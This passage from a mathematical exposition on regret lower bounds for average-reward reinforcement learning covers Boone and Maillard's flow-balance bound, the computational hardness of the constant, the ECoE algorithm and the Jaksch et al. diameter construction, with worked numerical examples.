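Boone and Maillard illustrate the problem with an example that has two states, Home and Away. At Home the learner can stay, for a mean reward of 2/3, or step out to Away, for a mean reward of 1/3. The only action in Away is to step back, which has a mean reward of 2/3. Every reward is 0 or 1, and the learner knows where each action leads but not its mean reward.

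Staying at Home forever earns 2/3 per step and going back and forth earns 1/2, so $g^*=2/3$. The optimality equation gives both states the same bias, so stepping out has a gap of 1/3 and stepping back has a gap of zero. However, no optimal policy keeps stepping back.

The formula of the last section counts only the step out. A rival has to raise its mean above 2/3, so each try gives evidence of $\mathrm{kl}(1/3,2/3)=0.231$. This leads to 4.3 tries per unit of $\log T$ and a constant of 1.44.

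The true constant is 2.57 because both halves of the proof fail. One half was the claim that raising a single pair above the maximum in the optimality equation always creates a better policy. Suppose we raise the mean of stepping back from 2/3 to 0.7. The pair now exceeds the maximum, but a policy that steps back and then stays at Home uses it only once, so its gain is still 2/3 and the changed model is not a rival.

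The other half of the argument was that every rival must lift some suboptimal pair above the maximum, which the learner would notice after $\log T/C(s,a)$ tries. But in a model where stepping out gives a reward of 0.54 and stepping back gives 0.80, going back and forth averages 0.67 per step, which beats staying. The step out is still below the maximum, and the only pair above it is the step back. That pair has a gap of zero in the true model, so the formula requires no tries of it.

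### The bound for communicating models

Boone and Maillard's theorem covers any communicating model $M$ in a class of models. For every learner that is consistent on the class, it states that

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{\log T}\ \ge\ K(M)=\inf_{\mu}\ \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\Delta(s,a),$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the occupation measures of $M$ that satisfy

$$\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\mathrm{KL}_{s,a}(M\,\|\,M')\ \ge\ 1\qquad\text{for every confusing model }M'.$$

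The weight $\mu(s,a)$ stands for the number of visits to a pair per unit of $\log T$.

The objective is the regret identity from the second section, divided by $\log T$. Optimal pairs have zero gap, so $\mu$ can be arbitrarily large on them without increasing the objective.

The evidence constraint requires $\log T$ units of evidence against every confusing model, which becomes one unit after also dividing by $\log T$. Confusing models agree with $M$ on the optimal pairs, so weight on those pairs produces no evidence against them. If the class contains no confusing model, then $K(M)=0$ and the regret may grow more slowly than $\log T$.

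The remaining condition, that $\mu$ must satisfy flow balance, does not appear in the recurrent formula. In the Home and Away model, it means the learner steps back as often as it steps out.

Let $n$ be the number of round trips per unit of $\log T$. Each trip loses 1/3. A rival chooses a mean $x$ for the step out and a mean $y$ for the step back, and it makes the round trip better than staying if $x+y>4/3$. Each trip gives evidence of $\mathrm{kl}(1/3,x)+\mathrm{kl}(2/3,y)$ against it. Some rivals on the boundary $x+y=4/3$ are:

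| Rival's mean for stepping out | Rival's mean for stepping back | Evidence from stepping out | Evidence from stepping back | Trips needed per unit of $\log T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.231 | 0 | 4.3 |
| 0.600 | 0.733 | 0.145 | 0.011 | 6.4 |
| 0.536 | 0.798 | 0.083 | 0.047 | 7.7 |
| 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.057 | 0.082 | 7.2 |
| 0.400 | 0.933 | 0.009 | 0.312 | 3.1 |

The learner has to rule out all of them, so the hardest one sets the number of trips. To find it exactly, note that the derivative of $\mathrm{kl}(p,q)$ with respect to $q$ is $(q-p)/(q(1-q))$. At the minimum, moving a little reward from one step to the other must not change the total, which gives

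$$\frac{x-1/3}{x(1-x)}=\frac{y-2/3}{y(1-y)},\qquad x+y=\frac43.$$

The solution is $x\approx0.536$ and $y\approx0.798$, which gives evidence of 0.1298 per trip. The learner therefore needs $1/0.1298\approx7.7$ trips per unit of $\ln T$, and $K(M)=7.7/3\approx2.57$. Over $T=10^6$ steps, that is about 106 trips and a loss of about 35.

Without flow balance, we could put unlimited weight on stepping back, because its gap is zero. This would rule out every rival with $y\ne2/3$ without adding regret and leave only the first row, which gives 1.44 again. That is still a valid lower bound, since dropping a constraint can only lower a minimum, but no learner can reach it, because it would have to return from Away far more often than it goes there.

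### Why the exploratory visits must balance

The second section showed that the expected numbers of departures from and arrivals at each state differ by at most 1. Dividing all the counts by $\log T$ makes this difference vanish as $T$ grows, which might suggest that the limit is an occupation measure.

The limit need not exist, because a good learner spends nearly all of its $T$ steps on optimal pairs, so their counts divided by $\log T$ go to infinity. If we divide by $T$ instead, the limit exists but exploration vanishes from it. We therefore have to remove the optimal pairs from the balance before dividing by $\log T$.

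Boone's thesis illustrates how to do this with a three-state model. In state 1 the learner chooses between a usual action and an exploratory one, and states 2 and 3 have one action each. Optimal play moves between states 1 and 2. The exploratory action leads to state 3 with probability 0.4, and state 3 returns to each of the other two with probability 0.4 at every step. One run of 429 steps has these transitions:

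| Pair | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, usual action | 108 | 121 | 0 | 229 |
| State 1, exploratory action | 10 | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| State 2 | 125 | 49 | 0 | 174 |
| State 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |

State 1 has 247 departures and 246 arrivals, state 2 has 174 of each, and state 3 has 8 departures and 9 arrivals. If we delete the rows for the optimal pairs, which are those for the usual action and for state 2, then state 1 has 18 departures and 13 arrivals, and state 2 has 0 departures and 4 arrivals, so neither state is balanced. But if we treat states 1 and 2 as a single state, it has 18 departures and 17 arrivals, which are again within 1 of each other.

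The same thing happens in every model. Let $G$ be a group of states that optimal pairs connect with one another. An optimal pair in $G$ always leads to a state in $G$, because the policy that keeps using it stays there. Add up the balance equations for all the states in $G$. Each optimal pair then appears once as a departure from $G$ and once as an arrival in $G$, and it cancels. What is left is

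$$\sum_{\substack{s\in G\\(s,a)\text{ not optimal}}}\mathbb{E}[N_T(s,a)]-\sum_{(s,a)\text{ not optimal}}\mathbb{E}[N_T(s,a)]\,p(G\mid s,a)=\Pr(S_1\in G)-\Pr(S_{T+1}\in G),$$

where $p(G\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving into $G$. The right side is never larger than 1 in size. Boone and Maillard call the model with each group merged into one state a contraction. Their own proof balances the transitions that actually occur and then needs a separate lemma to replace observed frequencies with true probabilities. Working with expected counts from the start makes that lemma unnecessary.

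We can now divide by $\log T$ and take a limit. We choose a sequence of horizons along which $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/\log T$ approaches its lower limit. If this limit is infinite, the bound holds trivially. Otherwise, by the second section, the expected number of steps outside the optimal pairs is at most a constant times the regret plus a constant. The expected counts of these steps, divided by $\log T$, are therefore bounded, and along some subsequence they converge to weights $\nu$. These weights balance exactly in the merged model. They provide at least one unit of evidence against every confusing model, since the deleted visits contributed none. Their total gap is the limit of $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/\log T$, so this limit is at least the minimum of the problem in the merged model.

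The theorem is stated for the original model, but weights that balance after merging may not balance before it. In the table, for example, the learner always leaves for state 3 from state 1 but comes back to state 2 in four cases out of seven. We can restore balance by adding optimal steps that carry the flow from state 2 to state 1. State 2 leads to state 1 with probability 0.7, so each return to state 2 needs $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ extra visits there on average. These visits have zero gap and give no evidence against a confusing model, so they add no regret and leave the constraints unchanged. Such a repair always exists because a learner that picks at random among the optimal pairs of a group gets from any state in the group to any other in finite expected time. Boone and Maillard prove this with Farkas' lemma, a standard test for whether linear inequalities have a solution. The two problems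 therefore have the same minimum, so the theorem can be stated without merged states.

### When flow balance costs nothing

If one group contains all the states, merging leaves a single state. Every pair becomes a loop, so any set of weights balances and the constraint disappears. This is the case from the last section, where optimal play can get from any state to any other.

The formula for single pairs can fail even when every state lies on some optimal loop, although Boone and Maillard also describe its condition that way. Suppose there are two rooms, and the mean reward is 0.5 for staying and 0.4 for crossing in either direction. Staying is optimal in both rooms, so the optimal pairs cover every state, but they form two separate groups. Each crossing has a gap of 0.1 and adds the bandit constant 4.97, so the formula gives 9.93. However, raising the mean of one crossing to just above 0.5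 does not create a better policy, because the learner has to cross back for 0.4. A rival model must raise the two means to a total of more than 1, and the one hardest to rule out puts both just above 0.5. Each round trip adds 0.2 to the regret and gives $2\times0.0201$ of evidence against that model, so the constant is 4.97.

So the per-pair formula can also be too high outside its proper setting, here by a factor of two. This is the more dangerous error when judging an algorithm, because a value that is too high is not a lower bound.

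### Known transitions

Suppose the learner knows all the transition probabilities and has to learn only the rewards. Rivals then differ from the true model only in rewards, and a policy visits each state equally often in all of them. With the visit shares $\mu^\pi$, a rival with mean rewards $r'$ makes $\pi$ better than the old optimum if

$$\sum_s\mu^\pi(s)\big[r'(s,\pi(s))-r(s,\pi(s))\big]\ >\ \sum_s\mu^\pi(s)\,\Delta(s,\pi(s)).$$

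The left side is what the policy gains from the change, and the right side is what it loses in the true model. The condition is linear in $r'$, so finding the hardest rival for one policy is a convex problem. Boone and Maillard note that lower bounds for this setting previously existed only for deterministic transitions.

Boone's three-state model illustrates the effect of random transitions. Its mean rewards are 0.6 for the usual action, 0.7 for the exploratory action, 0.5 in state 2 and 0.1 in state 3, and its optimal gain is 0.558. The exploratory action has the higher immediate reward, but it can lead to state 3, and its gap is 0.104. Each try leads to state 3 with probability 0.4, and a stay there lasts 1.25 steps on average, so flow balance requires an average of 0.5 steps in state 3 per try.

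Let the rewards be 0 or 1 with these means. If a rival raises the mean of the exploratory action to $x$ and that of state 3 to $y$, the condition becomes

$$(x-0.7)+\tfrac12(y-0.1)>0.104.$$

The hardest rival to detect has $x=0.775$ and $y=0.157$. Each try gives 0.0222 of evidence, about a third of it from state 3. The learner therefore needs 45 tries per unit of $\log T$, and the constant is 4.68. The formula for single pairs would raise only $x$, to 0.804, and give 32 tries and a constant of 3.38.

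### Deterministic transitions

When each action leads to one known state, the theorem reduces to the bound of Tranos and Proutiere from the second section.

Their bound becomes explicit if no two cycles share a state-action pair. Cycles may still meet in a state. Each cycle $C$ then behaves like an arm of a bandit. A lap loses $|C|\,(g^*-g_C)$, where $|C|$ is the length of the cycle and $g_C$ is its average reward. The evidence per lap, $I(C)$, is the smallest total KL divergence that lifts the average to $g^*$. The constant is

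$$K(M)=\sum_{C:\ g_C<g^*}\frac{|C|\,(g^*-g_C)}{I(C)}.$$

The Home and Away model is the smallest case, with one suboptimal cycle, a loss of 1/3 per lap and $I(C)=0.1298$.

Tranos and Proutiere apply this to a corridor in which the learner can step left or right, so every cycle goes back and forth between two neighbouring states. They also give a closed form for the hardest rival, which raises both means on the cycle by the same amount. This formula is correct for Gaussian rewards with equal variances, but not for rewards of 0 or 1. In the Home and Away model, it gives the row of the table with means 0.5 and 0.833. This row leads to 7.2 trips, but 7.7 are necessary.

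When cycles share a pair, their separate contributions can no longer be added together. For example, if there is a second way to step back from Away, with a mean of 1/2, each way back forms a cycle with the same step out. Treated separately, the two cycles would contribute 2.57 and 1.87, a total of 4.44. But evidence about the step out helps rule out rivals that favour either cycle, so the learner needs only about 8.5 steps out per unit of $\log T$, of which 6.6 return the old way and 1.8 the new way. The constant is therefore only about 3.1.

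Tranos and Proutiere conclude that navigating a deterministic model need not add to a learner's regret. The corridor supports this, since its constant does not depend on how far a cycle is from the optimal one. The claim holds for travel between cycles, because a learner that reaches a distant cycle can do many laps before it leaves. It does not hold for the steps of the cycle itself, since a trip to Away lasts exactly one step and each new trip adds regret again.

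### Bandits with switching costs

The same distinction explains the surprising result that a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for changing arms does not affect the constant in a bandit's regret lower bound. As an MDP, this bandit has one state per arm. Staying gives the arm's reward, while switching takes a step and gives $-\lambda$. Boone and Maillard's theorem yields the ordinary bandit constant for this MDP, a result they credit to Agrawal and others in 1988.

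With success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 and $\lambda=1$, switching to the worse arm and back loses $2\times(0.5+1)=3$ by itself. The constant is still 4.97, the same as with no switching loss.

This is because staying on the worse arm leads back to the same state, which satisfies the balance constraint by itself, so $\mu$ can put weight on staying and none on switching. The learner gets all the evidence it needs from staying, because every model in the class has the same switching cost. A learner must switch to an arm before it can stay there, but it can make the number of switches arbitrarily small relative to the number of stays by making its visits longer.

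The policy version of the bound makes this precise. Boone shows that $K(M)$ is the smallest possible ratio of reward lost per step to evidence gained per step, over all policies that take every action with positive probability. Such a policy has to switch now and then. If it plays the worse arm $n$ times per visit, a visit loses $3+0.1n$ and gives $0.0201n$ of evidence:

| Plays per visit | Reward lost per unit of evidence |
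|---|---|
| 1 | 154 |
| 10 | 19.9 |
| 100 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 |

The ratio approaches its lower limit of 4.97, but no such policy reaches it. A learner can still achieve this constant by making its visits longer as $\log T$ grows. The number of visits then grows more slowly than $\log T$, and so does the total switching cost.

At realistic horizons, the reward lost to travel can still make up most of the regret. For a million steps, the formula gives 686 plays of the worse arm and a loss of 69. If each visit lasts 100 plays, the learner makes about seven trips and loses another 21 on travel. If $\lambda$ is 100, the same seven trips lose about 1,400, although the constant is still 4.97. $K(M)$ can therefore be small even when travel loses a lot of reward, because the learner can spread that loss over ever longer visits.

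An algorithm also has to use this possibility. Boone considers two rooms with equally good loops, where crossing between them earns no reward and only the loops' rewards vary across the class of models. Both loops are optimal, so there are no confusing models and $K(M)=0$. Co-exploration still requires a consistent learner to keep visiting both rooms. UCRL2 and the algorithms modelled on it work in episodes, and the number of episodes grows at least like $\log T$. Boone argues that they change rooms about that often, so they have logarithmic regret although the lower bound is zero.

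## Solving for the constant and building a learner that attains it

In the examples so far, we found $K(M)$ by hand because only one or two confusing models mattered. In general, the theorem for communicating models gives a linear program with infinitely many constraints. The objective and the flow balance are linear in the weights $\mu(s,a)$, and every confusing model adds one linear inequality. To explore at the optimal rate, a learner must also solve this program from data.

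### Adding one rival at a time

A natural method alternates between two steps. The first solves the program using only a small set of confusing models. The second looks for a confusing model against which the resulting weights give less than one unit of evidence, and adds it to the set.

In the Home and Away model, we start with the rival that raises only the step out, to just above 2/3. The program returns 4.3 round trips per unit of $\log T$. These trips give only 0.56 units of evidence against the rival with means 0.536 and 0.798, so we add that rival to the program. The program now returns 7.7 trips, no constraint is violated, and the constant is 2.57.

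If we only need a lower bound, we can stop early. Using only the rival with means 0.5 and 0.833 gives a valid but slightly weak constant of 2.4.

The first step, choosing $\mu$, is easy because the evidence against the hardest rival is a concave function of $\mu$, so the weights for which it is at least 1 form a convex set. Boone's thesis suggests that this concavity makes the step hard even when the learner knows the transitions, but Boone's 2025 paper treats the problem as convex. The difficulty lies in the second step, the search for a rival.

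### The knapsack hidden in the search

Boone and Maillard prove that this search can be as hard as the knapsack problem, which asks whether some set of items has total weight at most $W$ and total value at least $V$.

In this construction, the learner can stay at a home state for a fixed reward or walk around a ring of $n$ stations. In the true model every station is ordinary and staying at home is optimal. In a rival model, any subset of the stations may be better than ordinary. If station $k$ is better, it adds about $v_k/4$ to the reward of a lap, and each lap gives evidence proportional to $w_k$ that it is ordinary. The constants are chosen so that walking the ring beats staying at home exactly when the $v_k$ of the better stations sum to at least $V$. The hardest rival to rule out is therefore the one whose better stations have the smallest total $w_k$ among the sets that reach $V$.

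With values 6, 5 and 4, weights 5, 4 and 3, and $V=9$, the lightest set is the last two stations, with total weight 7. With 40 stations there are more than a trillion subsets.

The exact results use some terms from complexity theory. A yes/no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" has one. The hardest problems in each class are called complete, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for them. The class $\Sigma_2^P$ contains questions like "is there an $x$ that works for every $y$?", and its hardest problems are presumably harder still.

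| Question | Complexity | Support |
|---|---|---|
| For given weights $\mu$, does the class contain a model with evidence below $\alpha$ and optimal gain above $\beta$? | NP-complete | Proved |
| Do given weights $\mu$ satisfy every evidence constraint? | coNP-complete | Proved |
| Is $K(M)$ at most $\rho$? | $\Sigma_2^P$-hard | Stated in the abstract, without a separate proof |

The two proofs concern discrete classes too large to list, such as the one with a model for every subset of stations. If a class is small enough to list, a computer can check every model.

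The third entry is doubtful for such classes. The construction shows that the question is coNP-hard, but a "no" answer also seems to have a short proof. By Helly's theorem, if finitely many convex sets in $d$ dimensions have no common point, then some $d+1$ of them have none. Here the sets are the half-spaces defined by the evidence constraints and the set of balanced weights with objective value at most $\rho$. So if no such weights satisfy every constraint, a list of at most $SA+1$ confusing models proves it, and one linear program checks the list. This puts the question in coNP if we ignore rounding in the logarithms, as the NP result does. It could then be $\Sigma_2^P$-hard only if NP = coNP, which few complexity theorists expect.

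Fast algorithms for the knapsack problem come within any chosen percentage of the optimum, so the hardness reduction does not rule out a fast approximation of $K(M)$.

### Convex classes

The proofs need each station to be either ordinary or better, with nothing in between. A convex class contains every mixture of its models, so the reduction fails. Boone and Maillard leave open whether the problem remains hard for convex classes, and Boone's thesis conjectures that it is even harder. The question still appears to be open in late 2026.

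The set of confusing models can be non-convex even when the model class is convex. Suppose staying at Home earns 0.3 per step. Walking out earns nothing and leads to a left or a right room with probability 1/2 each. Each room pays 0.4 on average and leads back Home, so a round trip earns 0.2 per step. In one confusing model, walking out leads left with probability 0.9, and the left room pays 0.9 and the right room 0.1. A round trip then earns 0.41 per step, which beats staying. Swapping left and right gives another confusing model. The average of the two leads to each room with probability 1/2 and pays 0.5 in both, so a round trip earns 0.25 per step. That is less than staying earns, so the averaged model is not confusing. A method that improves a confusing model by small steps can therefore stop at one that is not the hardest to distinguish from the true model.

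The same obstacle, a lack of convexity, arises in related problems. *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes* (2020), which studies how many samples a learner needs to find the best policy, contrasts MDPs with bandits, where the models that make a given arm the best form a convex set. *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a three-state example of the obstacle when testing a single policy. In *Adaptive Exploration for Multi-Reward Multi-Policy Evaluation* (2025), changing one transition probability from its true value of 0.5 to either 0.56 or 0.41 gives a confusing model, but changing it to their average does not. For episodic learning, *A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs* (2021) splits the confusing models into three groups. The first gives a problem with a closed-form solution and the second gives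 a convex problem, but the third involves products of unknown probabilities and is not convex in general.

### Cases that are easier to compute

The sum of $\Delta/C$ over suboptimal pairs can replace the full optimization program if optimal play can get from any state to any other and the model class lets each pair vary independently. Balsubramani gives a three-armed bandit where the second condition fails. Each arm has a known vector in the plane, and its mean reward is the inner product of that vector with an unknown one. Any two means determine the third, so no model in the class changes one arm alone, and the sum over single arms is 0 although the true constant is positive.

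If the learner knows the transitions and the class is convex, the search splits into one convex problem per suboptimal policy. But a model with ten states and ten actions per state has ten billion policies, of which only 90 differ from a given optimal policy in exactly one state and only 3,645 in exactly two.

Boone and Maillard therefore suggest examining only such neighbours. For each one, their procedure changes the model one pair at a time until the policy matches the optimal gain. The resulting model may not be the hardest rival for that policy, but its constraint is valid, so the final value is still a lower bound on $K(M)$. In ergodic models, changing one pair at a time is enough to recover the exact constant. At the other extreme, a better policy in the knapsack models may differ from the optimal one in nearly every state.

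The ratio of reward lost to evidence gained, which the last section used for switching costs, follows from the same program. Any balanced weights are a multiple $\lambda$ of long-run visit shares that sum to one. The smallest $\lambda$ that satisfies the evidence constraints is one divided by the evidence per step against the hardest rival. The cost is $\lambda$ times the loss per step, which is $g^*-g^\pi$ for a policy $\pi$ with those visit shares. So, as Boone shows,

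$$K(M)=\inf_{\pi}\ \frac{g^*-g^\pi}{\displaystyle\inf_{M'}\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\,\mathrm{KL}_{s,a}(M\,\|\,M')},$$

where $M'$ ranges over the confusing models and $\pi$ over the policies that take every action with positive probability. In a communicating model, each of these policies has a single set of visit shares $\mu^\pi$, wherever it starts.

The formula gives the learner a policy to follow, but it is no easier to compute, because the denominator still requires finding the hardest rival. In the Home and Away model, suppose a policy steps out with probability $x$. It makes $x/(1+x)$ round trips per step, and each trip adds 1/3 to the regret and 0.1298 to the evidence, so the ratio is 2.57 for every $x>0$. The ratio therefore determines how to explore but not how often, and an algorithm needs a separate rule to set the frequency.

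### Why the constant cannot simply be estimated

Estimating the model from data and computing $K$ for the estimate fails because $K$ is discontinuous. Boone demonstrates the discontinuity on a two-state model. Staying in state 2 gives a mean reward of 0.5, staying in state 1 gives 0.1, and crossing in either direction gives $0.5-\theta$. All rewards are 0 or 1, and the learner knows where each action leads.

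If $\theta=0$, crossing is as good as staying in state 2, so the learner can visit state 1 without loss. Its only suboptimal action is to stay there, and the constant is

$$K=\frac{4}{10\,\mathrm{kl}(0.1,0.5)}=1.09.$$

If $\theta$ is slightly positive, only staying in state 2 is optimal. The learner then has to establish that a round trip is worse, and each round trip loses $2\theta$ but gives only about $4\theta^2$ of evidence. This adds a term that grows like $1/(2\theta)$:

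| $\theta$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $K$ | 1.09 | 6.05 | 51.1 | 501 |

(Boone names a class in which only $\theta$ varies, but the value at $\theta=0$ requires that the reward for staying in state 1 can vary too. The table uses the class in which all four mean rewards are free.)

Suppose the true parameter is $\theta=0$. The estimate of $K$ then gets worse with more data. After 10,000 tries of each action, the estimated means are typically off by about 0.005, so the estimate of $K$ is around 100. After a million tries, the error is about 0.0005 and the estimate is around 1,000. The estimated set of optimal pairs is also almost always wrong, because the three best actions never look exactly tied.

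The constant is also discontinuous in bandits and ergodic models, but the index policies that attain it there do not compute it. They only compare the actions available in the current state, and mistaking a nearly optimal action for an optimal one does not change which states the learner can reach. In a communicating model, however, the set of optimal state-action pairs determines which states the learner can reach without loss.

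### Treating nearly optimal pairs as optimal

Boone's solution is to treat a state-action pair as optimal while the data leave its optimality in doubt. This makes navigation easier, and the learner can still reject the pair later if it turns out to be worse. The method, called leveling, adds each pair's estimated gap to its reward if the gap is below a threshold $\varepsilon$.

Suppose the estimated rewards in the two-state model are 0.501 for staying in state 2, 0.498 for crossing from 1 to 2, 0.497 for crossing from 2 to 1, and 0.1 for staying in state 1. The estimated gap of crossing from 2 to 1 is 0.007. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, leveling raises the reward for that crossing to 0.504. A round trip then earns 0.501 per step, the same as staying in state 2, so the three optimal pairs are tied again. Staying in state 1 has a gap of about 0.4, so it remains suboptimal.

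Leveling recovers the correct optimal pairs if $\varepsilon$ is larger than a constant times the estimation error and smaller than the difference in gain between the best policy and the best suboptimal one. Since this difference is unknown, $\varepsilon$ must shrink over time, but more slowly than the error.

Boone also requires the exploration policy to give every action a minimum share and adds a small quadratic term to the cost so that the solution is unique. The modified constant varies continuously with the model and converges to $K(M)$ as all three adjustments shrink.

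### Travelling between separate optimal regions

A consistent learner has to keep visiting every optimal region (co-exploration, in the third section's terms). If the regions are far apart, the regret depends on how often the learner travels between them.

UCRL2 and its successors make on the order of $\log T$ trips because they compute a new policy whenever the visit count of some pair has doubled. They favour whatever is most uncertain, so the new policy tends to move to the region they have visited less. These trips add a multiple of $\log T$ to the regret, and the multiple can exceed $K(M)$ even when $K(M)$ is positive.

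In one example, two rooms are joined by two one-way roads of ten steps each, one in each direction. The average reward per step is 0.5 for staying in either room and 0.1 on the roads. The learner knows the layout but not the rewards. A one-way trip loses 4 compared with staying. The only suboptimal cycle is the full circuit, which loses 8 and gives $20\times0.368=7.36$ of evidence, so $K(M)=1.09$. At a million steps, $K(M)\log T$ is 15, which is the loss from about two circuits. A learner that changes rooms each time the number of steps doubles makes about 20 one-way trips and loses 80, and the ratio between the two losses does not shrink as $T$ grows.

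Under Boone's rule, the learner travels to the other region only when its visit count there falls below the square root of its count in the current region. If the first trip comes after 4 visits, the next three come after 16, 256 and 65,536.

| Steps | Trips when counts double | Trips under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | 10 | 3 |
| $10^6$ | 20 | 4 |
| $10^{12}$ | 40 | 5 |

The number of trips now grows like $\log\log T$, so the regret they add becomes negligible compared with $\log T$. The less visited room still gets about $\sqrt T$ visits, far above the order $\log T$ threshold that co-exploration requires it to exceed. Any power of $T$ with an exponent between 0 and 1 would work in place of the square root.

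### The ECoE algorithm

Boone's algorithm, ECoE (for exploration, co-exploration and exploitation), combines these parts. It works in short phases. At the start of each phase, at step $t$, it does the following:

1. It estimates the model from the data, finds the optimal pairs by leveling, and splits them into regions that are connected only by suboptimal pairs.
2. It computes an exploitation policy, which chooses at random among the leveled optimal actions, and an exploration policy from the modified constant.
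3. If the current state is outside every optimal region, it takes one step with the exploration policy and ends the phase.
4. Otherwise it tests whether evidence is missing. It looks for a model $M'$ that is confusing for the estimate $\hat M$, agrees with it on the leveled optimal pairs and on every pair with at least $(\log t)^2$ visits, and satisfies
$$\sum_{s,a}N_t(s,a)\,\mathrm{KL}_{s,a}(\hat M\,\|\,M')\ \le\ (1+\varepsilon_t)\log t,$$
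where $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks to zero. If such a model exists, the algorithm explores for one step.
5. If no evidence is missing, it applies the square-root rule. If another region has too few visits, it takes one step with the exploration policy, and it keeps doing so in later phases until it reaches some optimal region.
6. If none of these conditions holds, it exploits until it returns to the state where the phase began. If an unexpected transition takes it out of the region, it ends the phase at once.

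In the Home and Away model, once the estimates are accurate and $\varepsilon_t$ is small, the fourth step has the learner make round trips until it has completed about $7.7\log t$ of them, the rate that the lower bound requires.

ECoE computes new policies far more often than UCRL2. This adds no regret, because it usually stays in the same region.

### What the guarantee covers

Boone proves that, for every communicating model $M$ in the class and every starting state,

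$$\mathrm{Reg}(T;M)\ \le\ K(M)\log T+o(\log T).$$

Together with the lower bound, this shows that $K(M)$ is the exact constant. The theorem has these conditions:

- Rewards are 0 or 1, and every mean lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- The learner knows the states and actions, and there are finitely many.
- For each pair, the learner either knows the transition probabilities exactly or knows nothing about them, and each pair can vary on its own.
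- An oracle computes the modified constant and performs the test for missing evidence.

The classes in the third condition are convex, so the difficulty of replacing the oracle is Boone and Maillard's open question. Boone believes a version with a reasonable running time exists, at least when there are few pairs.

The theorem gives no rate for the $o(\log T)$ term, which can be very large. Boone states the result for a leveling threshold of $1/\log\log t$, which is 0.38 at a million steps and still 0.18 at $10^{100}$ steps. The algorithm treats a pair as optimal until the threshold falls below that pair's gap.

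Consider the bandit with success probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, which satisfies all the conditions. The gap of 0.1 stays below the threshold $1/\log\log t$ until roughly step $10^{9566}$. Until then, the algorithm counts both arms as optimal, finds no confusing model to test, and plays each arm half the time. After a million steps its regret is about 50,000, while $K(M)\log T$ is 69. Other thresholds also meet the conditions of the proof, and one that shrinks faster might avoid much of this regret.

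Even a well-tuned algorithm may have to incur more regret than $K(M)\log T$ at finite horizons. Boone and Maillard conjecture that co-exploration makes the next term in the best learners' regret a positive multiple of $\log\log T$. In bandits with bounded rewards, the corresponding term is negative.

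## Proving a worst-case bound with the diameter or the bias span

Unlike the $K(M)\log T$ bound, a worst-case bound holds at a specific number of steps $T$. To prove one, we need a set of models that are hard to tell apart in $T$ steps but require different behavior. Jaksch and colleagues built such a set in 2010, and most later bounds for this setting use a variant of it.

### A good action hidden in a slow model

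The building block is the Low/High model with more actions. Each step earns 0 in Low and 1 in High, and High returns to Low with a small probability $\delta$. In Low, one good action moves to High with probability $\delta+\varepsilon$, and every other action does so with probability $\delta$. The learner knows all of this except which action is good.

The optimality equation gives the value of High over Low and the optimal gain:

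$$h=\frac1{2\delta+\varepsilon},\qquad g^*=\frac{\delta+\varepsilon}{2\delta+\varepsilon}.$$

An ordinary action's probability of reaching High is $\varepsilon$ lower than the good action's, so its gap is $\varepsilon h\approx\varepsilon/(2\delta)$. A learner that never finds the good action spends half its time in each state, so it loses about $\varepsilon/(4\delta)$ per step.

Jaksch and colleagues then join $\lfloor S/2\rfloor$ copies of this model, only one of which contains the good action. Each copy has $A'=\lfloor (A-1)/2\rfloor$ actions of the kind described. The remaining actions link the Low states into a tree in which each state has up to $A'$ children. A move along the tree takes one step and earns no reward. The longest trip in the joined model starts in High in one copy, falls to Low, crosses the tree and climbs to High in another copy. Falling and climbing take $1/\delta$ steps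 each on average, which is $D/2$ steps in total when $\delta=4/D$. A diameter of $D$ leaves another $D/2$ steps, more than enough to cross the tree.

The learner must search $m=\lfloor S/2\rfloor A'$ candidate pairs, which is about $SA/4$. We can merge all the Low states into one state with $m$ actions, and all the High states into one. Merging can only help the learner, because the learner can still copy any behavior from the tree and can skip the travel. A lower bound for the merged model therefore also holds for the tree.

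*Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the regret that the merged model leaves out. A move towards the good copy has gap 0, and a move away from it has gap $2g^*$. Moves towards the good copy can outnumber moves away by at most $L$, the length of the longest path in the tree. Apart from $L$ moves, travel therefore adds an average regret of at least $g^*$, about half a unit of reward, per move. A learner with many steps can stay in each copy for a long time, so travel adds little regret for large $T$.

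### Balancing the loss against the evidence

For small $\varepsilon$, each try of a candidate gives evidence of

$$\mathrm{kl}(\delta,\delta+\varepsilon)\approx\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\delta}=\frac{\varepsilon^2D}{8},$$

and missing the good action loses about $\varepsilon D/16$ per step. As with the two-armed example in the first section, the hardest difference is one that the learner can only just detect, so the evidence about each candidate over the whole run should be of order 1. About $T$ tries spread over about $SA$ candidates give $\varepsilon^2D\cdot T/(SA)\approx1$, so $\varepsilon\approx\sqrt{SA/(DT)}$. The total loss is then of order

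$$T\cdot\varepsilon D\approx\sqrt{DSAT}.$$

The evidence inequality from the third section makes this precise. Let $M_0$ be the merged model without a good action and $M_j$ the one in which candidate $j$ is good. Write $\mathbb E_0$ and $\mathbb E_j$ for averages in these models, and $n_j$ for the number of times the learner tries $j$. Take $M_0$ as the true model, $M_j$ as the rival and $Z=n_j/T$. Pinsker's inequality in the form $\mathrm{kl}(p,q)\ge2(p-q)^2$ then gives

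$$\mathbb E_j[n_j]\ \le\ \mathbb E_0[n_j]+T\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_0[n_j]\,\mathrm{kl}(\delta,\delta+\varepsilon)}.$$

In $M_0$ the process spends about half its steps in Low whatever the learner does, so the average of $\mathbb E_0[n_j]$ over the $m$ candidates is about $T/(2m)$. The square root is concave, so averaging the inequality over $j$ gives

$$\frac1m\sum_j\frac{\mathbb E_j[n_j]}{T}\ \lesssim\ \frac1{2m}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{T}{8m\delta}}.$$

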